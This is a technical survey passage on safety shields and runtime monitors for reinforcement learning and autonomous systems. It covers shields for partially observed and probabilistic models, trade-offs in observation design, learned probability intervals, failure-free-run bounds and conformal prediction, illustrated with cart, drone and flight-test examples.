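*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield that tracks the set of possible states. After each action and observation, the new set contains every state that the action could have reached from some state in the old set and that could have produced the observation. This update does not use the probabilities, so a transition with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a certain one.

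When the monitor sees only part of the state, the shield has to determine whether the system can stay safe for whole sets of possible states. Computing an ordinary shield and then keeping only the actions it allows in every possible state is not enough. Suppose a robot is driving towards a fork with a trap behind one of the two exits, and it can't turn back once it gets there. An ordinary shield would let it approach the fork, because a robot that knew where the trap was could take the other exit. But if the robot can't tell which exit is safe, no action at the fork is safe in both possible states, so the shield has to keep the robot from reaching it.

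The number of these sets grows exponentially with the number of states. A model with 20 states has about a million of them, and one with 40 states has about a trillion.

How accurate the model has to be depends on the task. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the model must include every transition that can happen, though it may also include some that can't. Carr and colleagues note that such a shield can end up blocking every action, so they also require that the robot can still reach its goal. The model must then contain exactly the possible transitions, since an imaginary one could make a dead end look like a route to the goal. The shield still sets no limit on how long the robot may take to get there.

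The team also gave a learning agent the set of possible states without blocking any of its actions. This helped the agent learn, but it still made unsafe choices.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the computation by splitting the model into parts. In one of its examples, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid with five traps. The agent doesn't know which of four cells it started in, and each move takes it one or two cells. It observes only whether its current cell is a trap, the exit or neither. The researchers divide the grid into quadrants and compute a shield for each. Each quadrant's model also includes the neighbouring cells that the agent could enter in one move.

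If the agent could be in two quadrants at once, it may take only actions that both quadrants' shields allow. The safety proof is again by induction. Every cell the agent could enter next belongs to at least one quadrant's model, and that quadrant's shield blocks the action if the cell is a trap.

The researchers compared this method with a single shield for the whole model in four simulated tasks. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a grid with traps. In Refuel, a rover must avoid obstacles without running out of energy. In Evade, the agent flees from a faster robot, and in Intercept, it must catch a robot before the robot escapes. For each task, the table gives the largest model for which the single shield's computation finished, and the next larger model. The time limit was 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

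| Task | States in the full model | Single shield | Shields for the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel(10,12) | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | timed out | 860 s |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evade(10,2) | 16,391 | timed out | 1,609 s |
| Intercept(10,1) | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
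| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

Where Carr and colleagues report the number of states, their new method handles models at most about five times larger than the single shield does on the same task. These figures do not support their claim that the method handles models two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could. They also computed shields for a bigger Evade model, in 9,601 seconds, but do not give its size.

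Agents without a shield broke the safety rules 3,153 times on average during training and 1,023 times afterwards. Agents with a single shield or several smaller ones never broke them. During training, agents reached their goal in 90% of runs with a single shield, 75% with several smaller shields and 25% with no shield. After training, agents with either kind of shield reached it in 95% of runs.

The method still requires someone to choose a good way to split the model by hand. The number of sets still grows exponentially within each part, and the guarantee fails if the real system can make a transition that the model leaves out.

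Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that tracking every possible state can also be too cautious. A neural network that interprets camera images may occasionally confuse almost any two states, and a monitor that has to treat every such confusion as possible can rule out very few states. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use labelled data to estimate how often the network makes each error, and express each error rate as a range.

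In their worked example, the system is in one of two states, and the probability of state 1 is between 40% and 60%. The network then produces an output that it gives 70–90% of the time in state 1 and 20–40% of the time in state 2. This raises the probability of state 1 to between 54% and 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires at least 50% certainty admits it, but one that requires 60% blocks it. A shield that tracks only the possible states would block it because state 2 is still possible.

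This guarantee is weaker than a worst-case proof, and it holds only if the true error rates lie within the ranges estimated from the data. The computation is too slow for the largest models that Scarbro and Mangal tested. A faster version based on sampling can handle larger models, but they give no such guarantee for it.

### A trade-off that no monitor can avoid

Wan and colleagues prove that if a safe and an unsafe state produce readings that are too similar, every monitor must either allow risky actions or reject safe ones, whatever algorithm it uses.

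Their theorem measures similarity by the total variation distance δ. The probability of a "yes" to a yes-or-no question about the readings, such as whether the distance sensor shows more than 14.3 m, may differ between the two states. δ is the largest such difference for any question. It is 0 if the readings have the same distribution in both states, and 1 if the readings always reveal which of the two states the system is in.

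Now suppose an action is viable in state x but not in state x′. Let α be an upper limit on the probability that the monitor admits a non-viable action in x′. Let β be an upper limit on the probability that it rejects the viable action in x. Then

> α + β + δ ≥ 1

The proof takes three steps:

- In x′, the monitor admits the action with a probability of at most α.
- Whether the monitor admits the action is a yes-or-no question about the readings. (If the monitor also uses random numbers, they count as readings.) The probability of admission in x is therefore at most δ higher than in x′, so it is at most α + δ.
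- In x, the monitor has to admit the action with a probability of at least 1 − β. So 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which is the inequality above.

For the cart, suppose the speed is known to be exactly 10 m/s and the distance sensor's error is equally likely to be anything between −0.5 and +0.5 m. Full acceleration is viable at 14.2 m but not at 13.8 m. The sensor reads between 13.7 and 14.7 m when the true distance is 14.2 m, and between 13.3 and 14.3 m when it is 13.8 m. The test that best distinguishes the two distances is whether the reading is above 14.3 m. This happens 40% of the time at 14.2 m and never at 13.8 m, so δ = 0.4. If the designers accept a 5% risk of allowing full acceleration at 13.8 m, any monitor that relies on this one reading must reject it at 14.2 m at least 55% of the time.

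Five independent readings per decision relax the trade-off by raising δ to 0.92, so the lower bound on α + β falls to 0.08. But if the sensor's error is a constant offset, all five readings are the same and δ stays at 0.4.

A companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026), calculates how far apart two states must be if the errors follow a normal distribution. To keep both α and β at 5%, the states must differ by at least 3.29 standard deviations. At that distance δ is 0.90, so α, β and δ add up to exactly 1 and the inequality cannot be improved. If the cart's sensor had a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a single reading would be enough to tell apart states 0.66 m from each other. The monitor would need three independent readings for the two states above, which are 0.4 m apart.

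If the two states look exactly alike, δ is 0 and more readings do not help. A monitor that always rejects the action has α = 0 and β = 1, and one that always admits it has α = 1 and β = 0. Any other monitor can lower one error rate only by raising the other. Control theorists have known since the 1980s that a controller cannot make different decisions in situations it cannot tell apart. Wan and colleagues do not claim to have discovered this case, but they add error rates and situations that a monitor can partly tell apart.

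### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns a single decision, and α is the risk when the system is already in the unsafe state x′. If the system rarely or never reaches that state, the overall risk can be much smaller than α, so the theorem does not imply that partially observed systems are always unsafe.

To certify an action, the monitor has to rule out every state in which the action is not viable. The theorem does not imply that telling two states apart is enough. Suppose the cart has a speedometer but no distance sensor. The monitor can then distinguish being 20 m away at 5 m/s from being 13 m away at 10 m/s. But a reading of 5 m/s is also consistent with being 3.5 m away, where full acceleration is not viable, so the monitor cannot certify full acceleration from that reading.

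Wan and colleagues show that this matters when engineers decide which sensors to use. In one example, engineers must divide a fixed number of measurements between two sensors. Using only one sensor is best for telling two particular states apart, but then the monitor can never certify the action. Giving that sensor 63% of the measurements and the other sensor 37% produces the smallest safety margin.

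When a monitor cannot tell a safe state from an unsafe one, Wan and colleagues see three options that preserve a worst-case guarantee:

- **Exclude the unsafe state at design time.** Engineers could fit a limiter that keeps the cart below 9 m/s on the last 20 m before the obstacle. If they prove that the limiter works, the cart can never be 13.8 m away at 10 m/s, and the monitor can ignore that state whatever the sensor shows.
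- **Use only actions that are viable in both states.** Coasting at 10 m/s is viable from 13.5 m. If the sensor shows 14.0 m, the true distance is at least 13.5 m, so the cart can coast without finding out whether it is 14.2 or 13.8 m away.
- **Engage the fallback controller.** If the sensor shows 13.6 m, the cart could be only 13.1 m away, so neither accelerating nor coasting is viable in every possible state. Full braking still works, because it needs only 12.5 m.

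The fallback must be safe in every state the monitor cannot rule out. If a drone's fallback is to land immediately, that fallback is not safe when the drone cannot tell whether it is above a field or a lake. Engineers then have to make sure the drone never gets into that situation, just as a shield keeps the robot away from the fork.

Designers who do not require a worst-case guarantee can also allow an action that would be unsafe in some possible state, provided that state is unlikely enough. This requires a model of how likely each state is.

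## Guarantees when the environment is known only as probabilities

A worst-case proof doesn't account for how unlikely an event is, so it's no use against hazards that nobody can rule out. Suppose again that the cart's brakes fail completely in one braking out of a thousand. Any trip towards the obstacle might then end in a collision, so a monitor that allows no risk has to keep a parked cart parked forever. Engineers can instead limit the total risk, for example to a 1% chance of a collision per day, and build a monitor that keeps the system below that limit, though this is harder than forbidding all risk.

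### Markov decision processes

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), a POMDP in which the monitor observes the exact state. For each action available in a state, an MDP gives the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the system reached the current one. Unlike the game behind an ordinary shield, it treats the environment's response as random rather than worst-case.

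The primary controller's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy may depend on everything that has happened so far and may involve random choices. Together, an MDP and a policy determine the probability that the system ever reaches a forbidden state. Standard algorithms can compute the lowest such probability that any policy could achieve from a given state, which is called the state's minimum risk. It is zero for a parked cart, which can stay parked, and 0.1% for a cart that is already moving towards the obstacle and has room to brake once.

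An ordinary shield for an MDP allows only actions that do not increase the minimum risk. If starting a trip increases that risk from zero to 0.1%, the shield blocks every trip. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), one test agent crossed a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. The agent ignored safety and, without a shield, would have fallen into the pit in 12.5% of runs, which was within the limit of 20%. The ordinary shield still allowed only 2% of its actions.

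### Small risks that add up

A common remedy is to block an action only if it increases the minimum risk by more than a set factor. Heck and colleagues use a three-step example to show that this does not limit the total risk. In each of the first two steps, the controller can choose a safe action or one that causes a crash with 10% probability. In the third step, a 10% risk is unavoidable, so the minimum risk is 10% at every step.

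Suppose the limit is 20% and the shield allows any action that at most doubles the minimum risk. A risky action in the first step raises the risk to 10% + 90% × 10% = 19%, so the shield allows it. In the second step, the minimum risk is again 10%, so the shield allows a risky action there too. If the controller takes both risky actions, the probability of a crash is 27.1%. With twenty optional risks instead of two, the shield would allow them all, and the total risk would be 89%.

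The shield compares the risk just before and just after each action and ignores the risk the controller has already taken. But whether a risk is acceptable can depend on the past. If each trip carries a risk of 0.1% and the limit is 1% per day, the cart may make a tenth trip but not an eleventh, although its position and speed are the same both times.

The factor rule can also be too strict. If the minimum risk is zero, any multiple of it is zero too, so the shield blocks every risky action, just like an ordinary shield. A variant instead allows each action to add a fixed amount of risk. But if that amount is large enough to allow one trip, the shield will also allow a thousand trips, with a 63% chance of at least one collision.

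### Why a safe shield must block some safe policies

A better shield could use the whole history to track the accumulated risk. Heck and colleagues prove with a five-state example that even such a shield cannot, in general, both keep the total risk below the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

Each run starts with a random step that leads to a left or a right branch, with a probability of 50% each. In either branch, the controller can choose a harmless action or one that certainly ends in disaster. The limit on the total risk is 50%. There are four policies without random choices:

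| Action in the left branch | Action in the right branch | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0% | yes |
| disastrous | harmless | 50% | yes |
| harmless | disastrous | 50% | yes |
| disastrous | disastrous | 100% | no |

Suppose a shield never interferes with a policy that is within the limit. If the run goes left and the controller proposes the disastrous action, the shield has to allow it, because the controller might have chosen the harmless action had the run gone right. For the same reason, the shield has to allow the disastrous action if the run goes right. It therefore never interferes with a controller that would choose the disastrous action in both branches, and the total risk is 100%.

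The total risk depends on all the ways a run could have gone, but the shield observes only one of them. Remembering the history does not help, because the history in the left branch is the same whatever the controller would have done in the right branch. Blocking the action only some of the time does not help either, because it would still change policies that are within the limit.

The same problem arises for every limit strictly between 0% and 100%. With a limit of 10%, for example, a run might have a 5% chance of immediate disaster, a 10% chance of reaching the fork, and otherwise end safely. One disastrous choice then brings the total probability of disaster to exactly 10%, and two bring it to 15%. Only a limit of zero avoids the conflict, because a single disastrous action in any branch breaks the limit and the shield can block it without knowing about the other branches.

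### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues define three that give up part of one or the other.

The optimistic shield assumes the controller makes the safest choices everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk. Each action adds its increase in the minimum risk, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. The shield blocks an action if the running total would exceed the limit minus the minimum risk at the start. At the fork, the controller may add up to 50%. The disastrous action adds 50% × 100% = 50%, so the shield allows it in either branch. This shield never blocks a policy that is within the limit, but it can let the total risk rise to 100%.

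The pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the controller would have made the most dangerous choices everywhere else. It tracks how much risk the controller has avoided compared with the worst possible policy, and allows risky actions only once that total is large enough. At the fork, the worst policy has a risk of 100%, so the controller must first avoid 50 percentage points. A controller that proposes the disastrous action has avoided nothing yet, so the shield blocks it in both branches. The total risk always stays within the limit, but here it is zero although the limit permits 50%.

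A saturated shield also keeps the risk within the limit, but allowing any additional policy would exceed that limit. At the fork, one saturated shield allows the disastrous action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A third allows it with probability up to 30% on the left and up to 70% on the right. None of these is more permissive than the others. Which one interferes least depends on which actions the primary controller tries to take.

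Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP, but they have no general algorithm that computes one. Instead, they move towards one step by step, starting with the ordinary shield and going through a list of decisions that the controller has proposed. For each decision, they calculate the highest total risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed it. If that risk is still within the limit, they add the decision to the shield. The order matters because accepting a useless decision early can leave too little of the risk limit for a more useful one later.

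The list can come from an existing log, or the shield can grow between runs while the system operates, but the shield must not grow during a run. At the fork, a shield that updated itself immediately would accept the disastrous action in whichever branch the run had reached, and the total risk would again be 100%.

### How much permissiveness safety costs

The team tested the shields on four simulated tasks: the grid with the pit, a power management problem in which a system should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out, and two drone delivery tasks with obstacles and other drones. The table shows the results for agents that ignore safety, under a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the total risk, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

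| Task | Risk without a shield | Ordinary shield | Fixed increase per action | Grown between runs | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with pit | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Drone, small map | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Drone, large map | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

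The shield that allowed a fixed increase per action broke the limit in two of the four tasks, where it blocked nothing. On the large drone map, it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the provably safe shields did, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The step-by-step shields always stayed within the limit and allowed far more actions than the ordinary shield did. The figures for shields that grew between runs come from simulations, so they are slightly imprecise.

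The pessimistic shield was of little use because it allowed almost exactly the same actions as the ordinary one. The optimistic shield let the risk on the large drone map rise to 59%, almost three times the limit.

Heck and colleagues also tried shields that use only the current state, not the history. These did well on power management, where they allowed 92% of actions at a risk of 15.5%. In the grid with the pit, they were no better than the ordinary shield when the limit was 10%, while the shields with a memory allowed ten times as many actions.

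The computation was manageable. The researchers built the shields in the last column from a million recorded steps, but most were close to their final permissiveness after 40,000. On the small drone map, the shield that grew between runs could check about 700 actions per second, compared with 2,700 for the ordinary shield. No shield needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory.

### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

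The shields described so far rely on exact probabilities, which engineers rarely have. Engineers can estimate these probabilities from data, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact may be unsafe.

Suppose the cart's brakes fail in 0.1% of brakings, so that ten trips a day would just about use up the limit of 1%. A team that does not know this rate records 10,000 brakings and sees only five failures instead of the expected ten. The chance of seeing five or fewer is about 7%. A shield that relies on the resulting estimate of 0.05% would allow 20 trips a day, at a real risk of 2%, twice the limit.

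The remedy is an interval that contains the true rate with a chosen level of confidence. For five failures in 10,000 brakings, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.12%. A shield that uses the upper end would allow eight trips and keep the real risk below 1%. But it also blocks safe trips when the data are typical. Ten failures in 10,000 would give an upper end of 0.18%, and the shield would allow only five trips. With 100 failures in 100,000, it would allow eight.

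*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a whole MDP. The method uses a simulator to try every action in every state many times, and calculates an interval for the probability of each transition. It divides the permitted error among the intervals so that there is at least a 95% probability that all of them are correct. It then treats the problem as a game in which the controller chooses the actions and an opponent chooses the least favourable probabilities within the intervals.

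The controller starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. Whenever it proposes an action, it must also declare how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if the average of these budgets does not exceed the current budget, even under the least favourable probabilities. Each state's budget must be at least the minimum risk in that state, because the controller could not stay within a smaller one.

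At the fork, a controller that wants to take the disastrous action only on the left would declare a budget of 100% for the left branch and 0% for the right. The average is 50%, so the shield accepts these budgets. A controller with the opposite plan would declare the opposite budgets. This shield can therefore allow every safe policy. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which is about shields that have to judge an action without knowing what the controller would have done elsewhere. Here, the controller has to commit to how it divides the risk before it knows which branch it will reach.

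For the cart, the resulting guarantee would be:

> With 95% confidence, the probability of a collision is at most 1% per day under any policy that the shield accepts.

As with the bound from test runs, the 95% refers to how often data collection produces intervals that all contain the true probabilities, not to how the cart behaves. If unrepresentative samples cause an interval to miss the true probability, the shield may allow too much risk. The guarantee applies from the start of training, and the researchers also prove that the shield becomes less restrictive as samples accumulate. In the limit, the controller can do as well as under a shield built from the true probabilities.

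The team tested this on two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit, for example in the slippery version of Pacman. Once there was enough data to build a shield, it met the limit in the tests. The shield was very cautious at first, but with more samples the agents' rewards came close to those under a shield built from the true probabilities. Agents with shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards early on but frequently broke the limit with small or moderate numbers of samples.

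These experiments are good for detecting shields that fail often. They are less informative about rare failures, because each evaluation used only 15 runs and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. The evidence for the 95% guarantee therefore comes from the proof rather than the experiments.

The number of samples needed may be a serious obstacle in practice. The grid model of the cart had 700,000 combinations of state and action, so taking 20,000 samples of each would require 14 billion. The researchers reduce this number by sampling only what matters for safety, but for most systems only a simulator could supply so much data. The intervals then describe the simulator, and the guarantee carries over to the real system only if its probabilities match the simulator's.

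### Learning the probabilities under a shield

If there is no simulator that can start from any state, the system has to collect the data while it operates, and it should do so without causing too many accidents. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the shield and the agent learn at the same time. The software records all of the agent's transitions. After every 1,000 episodes, it recalculates the intervals and computes a new shield from them.

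This shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability, even under the least favourable probabilities within the intervals. If no action meets this standard, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest. With no data at the start, the intervals are so wide that nearly every decision falls under this exception. In four of the five test environments, most decisions met the 95% standard after one or two updates.

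The main difficulty is that the shield cannot tell a dangerous action from one the agent has hardly tried. It blocks both, so the agent never collects the data that would show the rarely tried action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by letting the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random among all actions. In two environments, agents that had to obey the shield even while exploring missed better routes.

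This method gives no guarantee on the total risk. Like the factor rule, the shield ignores risk the agent has already taken, except in the random steps. The standard way of calculating the intervals in these experiments also has no stated confidence level for a finite amount of data. The team tried another method whose intervals are all correct with 90% probability, but it needed more data and in some cases never became precise enough.

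In practice, the adaptive shields still prevented many accidents. In most environments, they allowed about as many safety violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities. In one task, the agent had to visit checkpoints close to a gravity well without crashing into it. Without a shield, the trained agents crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, they crashed in 3.9%, but their average reward fell from 30.4 to 8.3. A shield given the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.9 at a risk of 4.5%, so more than half of the loss came from not knowing the probabilities.

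Treating uncertainty more cautiously can lead to a more dangerous policy. In an aircraft collision avoidance task, 8.3% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe, above the shield's standard of 5%. The agent had found a mediocre route early and collected a lot of data on it. This narrowed the intervals for that route, so it looked safer than better routes that the agent had barely explored, and the shield kept the agent on it.

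The results also depended on settings that engineers have to choose. When the software updated the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the share of unsafe episodes rose to 12.9% in the aircraft task but fell to zero in the gravity task. How far the shield looked ahead mattered even more in a task with two roads, each 100 steps long, where the more rewarding road was dangerous. The agents took the dangerous road when the lookahead was 75 steps or fewer, making 40.1% of episodes unsafe, but took the safe road when it was 100 steps.

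### What engineers have to know in advance

The method of Brorholt and colleagues needs the transition graph, which lists the states that each action can lead to but not how likely they are. As with the shields for hidden states, an unnecessary transition only makes the shield more cautious. Here the effect fades as data accumulate, because the interval for that transition shrinks towards zero. A missing transition, however, is dangerous. If the graph for the cart leaves out skidding on a wet patch, the shield does not account for the risk of skidding, and more data about the listed transitions cannot correct this.

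The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can also use a known graph, but engineers can instead specify a minimum probability that every real transition must have. Samples alone can never prove that a transition is impossible, because it might be too rare to have appeared. With a specified minimum, the algorithm can rule out further transitions once those seen so far leave less than that much probability unaccounted for.

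This conclusion is wrong if the assumed minimum is too high. Suppose engineers assume that every transition has a probability of at least 1%, but the cart skids in 0.1% of cases. If they accept a 5% chance of error for this one interval and the cart behaves normally in 368 trials, the algorithm concludes that nothing else can happen. The chance that 368 trials contain no skid is 69%. The stated 95% confidence applies only if the assumed minimum is correct.

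Other methods avoid the transition model but cannot give such a guarantee. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to estimate from experience how likely a longer manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, is to finish safely. The agent then chooses risky manoeuvres less often. On a simulated city map, this reduced safety violations during training by 87% compared with an agent that chose among the same manoeuvres without a shield. But the researchers give no limit on how wrong the network's estimates can be after a given amount of training, so the estimates cannot be used to limit the total risk.

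## Statistical bounds from observed behaviour

Engineers still need a list of the system's states and actions to learn the probability intervals in the previous section, and nobody can write such a list for a robot that steers by camera images. Engineers can instead run the robot many times and count its failures or measure its prediction errors. These records can support a guarantee without a theory of how the system works, as long as future runs resemble the recorded ones.

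### Runs without a failure

The claim that a team could make after 3,000 clean runs of the cart is one case of a general rule. If a system fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the limit for p is where

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is about p = 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because e^(−4.6) is about 0.01.

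If exactly one run fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n. The team has to choose n in advance, because a team that keeps adding runs until the result looks good gets several chances to pass. If engineers repair the fault, the count starts again from zero, since the earlier runs tested a different system. The count also restarts after any update of the primary controller, whereas a proof for a monitored system still holds after such updates.

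Demonstrating very low failure rates through observation would take impractically long. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI systems, and developers to show statistically that their systems meet it. Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, for which they adopt a limit from aviation of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. To demonstrate this rate with 99% confidence, a developer would need 4.6 billion failure-free hours, which is about 525,000 years for one car or 53 years for 10,000 cars driving continuously.

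Levy and Perl's method would need far more data than that, because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality. With 99% confidence, this inequality limits the gap between the true and the observed average to

> √(ln(100)/(2n))

To make the gap as small as 10⁻⁹, n has to be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A camera taking 30 images per second would need 2.4 billion years to supply that many. The table compares the two methods at 99% confidence, assuming no trial fails.

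| Failure rate to demonstrate | Trials with the failure-free bound | Trials with Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every failure rate, including 50%, where results fluctuate most. It therefore does not account for how unlikely a long record without failures would be if the failure rate were high. Levy and Perl call it "notoriously conservative", but use it because their method averages scores between 0 and 1 instead of counting failures. Each score is the estimated probability that a random disturbance, such as glare, makes the network misread a given image.

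The method makes these estimates by fitting a normal distribution to the network's confidence scores, which lets it estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample. The estimate is accurate only if the distribution fits the scores well. In one comparison with an exact count, on a language model, the method estimated a robustness of 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the target failure rate.

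### A margin from past errors

A failure count can help a team decide whether to deploy a system, but it doesn't give the monitor anything to check during operation. Conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin that the monitor can check. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends the method for autonomous systems because it works with any predictor and any distribution of errors.

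Suppose a neural network predicts the cart's stopping distance from its speed, its load and a picture of the floor. The monitor needs to know how much to add to the prediction. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Choose α, the acceptable probability that the margin is too small.
2. Collect n calibration cases that the network has not trained on. Give each a score, here the actual stopping distance minus the predicted one.
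3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. Add this score to every new prediction.

Say the team makes nine test runs and accepts α = 20%. The scores, in metres, are −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the margin is the eighth smallest score, 0.5 m. If the network predicts a stopping distance of 12.2 m for the next run, the monitor reserves 12.7 m. The probability that the cart stops within that distance is at least 80%.

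The proof requires only that the nine old scores and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the ten scores is equally likely. This holds, for example, if all ten runs are independent and take place under the same conditions. Assume first that no two scores are equal.

- The new score is equally likely to be the smallest of the ten, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest.
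- It is within the margin exactly when fewer than eight of the old scores are below it, which means that it ranks eighth or lower among the ten.
- The probability of this is 8/10.

In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how the method chooses k. Tied scores can only raise it. Lindemann and colleagues note that, without ties, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the margin is hardly larger than necessary.

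The proof of the guarantee holds regardless of the network's quality. A bad network has large errors and so gets a large margin, which makes the monitor block more actions.

With too few calibration cases, k is larger than n and the margin is infinite. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 cases, a 99% guarantee needs at least 99, and a guarantee with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ needs at least 999,999,999. Conformal prediction therefore still requires large samples to bound rare failures.

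Successive moments of one run resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable with moments from other runs. A team can avoid this by taking one score per run, such as the run's largest error. The margin then covers the whole of the next run with the chosen probability. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate software tools, uses the same idea to set a monitor's threshold. Calibrating on whole episodes directly limits the probability of an unsafe episode, whereas a per-step limit would require engineers to divide the permitted risk by the number of steps.

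### What the probability averages over

The 80% in the example is an average over possible sets of calibration runs as well as possible next runs. With nine calibration runs, there is a 7% chance that the margin covers less than 60% of future runs, because the nine can happen to contain only small errors. With 999 calibration runs, the margin would almost always cover between 76% and 84%.

If a team sets its margin to the largest error in 19 runs, the margin covers the next run with 95% probability, averaged over all the teams that might do this. A team needs 59 runs to claim with 95% confidence that its own margin covers at least 95% of future runs. The calculation is the same as for failure-free runs, with an error beyond the margin counted as a failure.

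The guarantee also averages over easy and difficult cases, a problem that more calibration data of the same kind cannot solve. Suppose one run in twenty takes place on a wet floor, where the network always predicts too short a distance. A margin that covers every dry run but no wet run still satisfies a 95% guarantee, because 95% of runs are dry.

This happens in experiments too. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, predicted collisions of a small simulated car in a corridor. Under familiar conditions, the conformal margin was large enough in 92% of cases, which met the 90% target. Yet the monitor missed 34% of the violations.

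Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* that average guarantees can lead to catastrophic errors in a small share of states. One of the two stronger guarantees they describe holds separately for runs that satisfy the safety property and runs that violate it. The usual method is to calibrate each group separately, which can take a lot of data. If one run in a thousand ends in a violation, a team needs about 19,000 runs to collect the 19 violations that a 95% guarantee requires.

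The other guarantee would hold for every starting state. Cairoli and colleagues only approximate it, by giving more weight to calibration cases similar to the current state, so their guarantee applies to a neighbourhood of the state and not to the state itself.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a similar division for monitors of neural networks. They sort recorded inputs into boxes of similar cases and compute a separate error bound for each box. If no errors are observed, the 95% bound is about 1% for a box with 300 cases and 26% for a box with ten. The monitor also needs a bound on how often a new input falls outside all the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the two bounds into one for the whole system.

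### Predicting a violation

Predictive monitors estimate how small the safety margin will become over the next few seconds. For a drone flying among buildings, this could be its smallest distance to any wall in that time. A negative value means the monitor predicts a violation.

If the system behaves randomly, each state can lead to many futures, and simulating thousands of them during operation usually takes too long. Cairoli and colleagues instead train a model in advance to predict a range for the future safety margin, and use conformal prediction to correct the range. The monitor predicts that the drone will stay safe if the whole range is above zero, and predicts a violation if it is all below zero. If the range includes zero, the outcome is uncertain, and a cautious design would switch to the fallback. A variant predicts how soon a violation could occur, which helps determine how much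 time is left to intervene.

The choice of calibration runs determines which kind of mistake the guarantee covers. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor on successful runs only. This limits the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises a false alarm, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy the guarantee. To limit missed violations, engineers have to calibrate on failed runs, and the resulting guarantee does not limit false alarms.

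The robot monitor's guarantee also does not cover tasks missing from the calibration runs, because runs of those tasks are not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

### Warnings for test pilots

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that limits missed violations. Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to find out how a new aircraft behaves, because nobody knows its exact dynamics beforehand. The monitor should signal the pilot to abort at least 0.25 seconds before the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity.

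The team simulated aircraft with characteristics chosen at random from a known range. In each run, a simulated pilot pushed the rudder fully to one side for a second and then fully to the other for a second. The team repeated this until it had 50 runs that became unsafe, and recorded each aircraft's state 0.25 seconds before the violation. It also kept the safe runs as examples.

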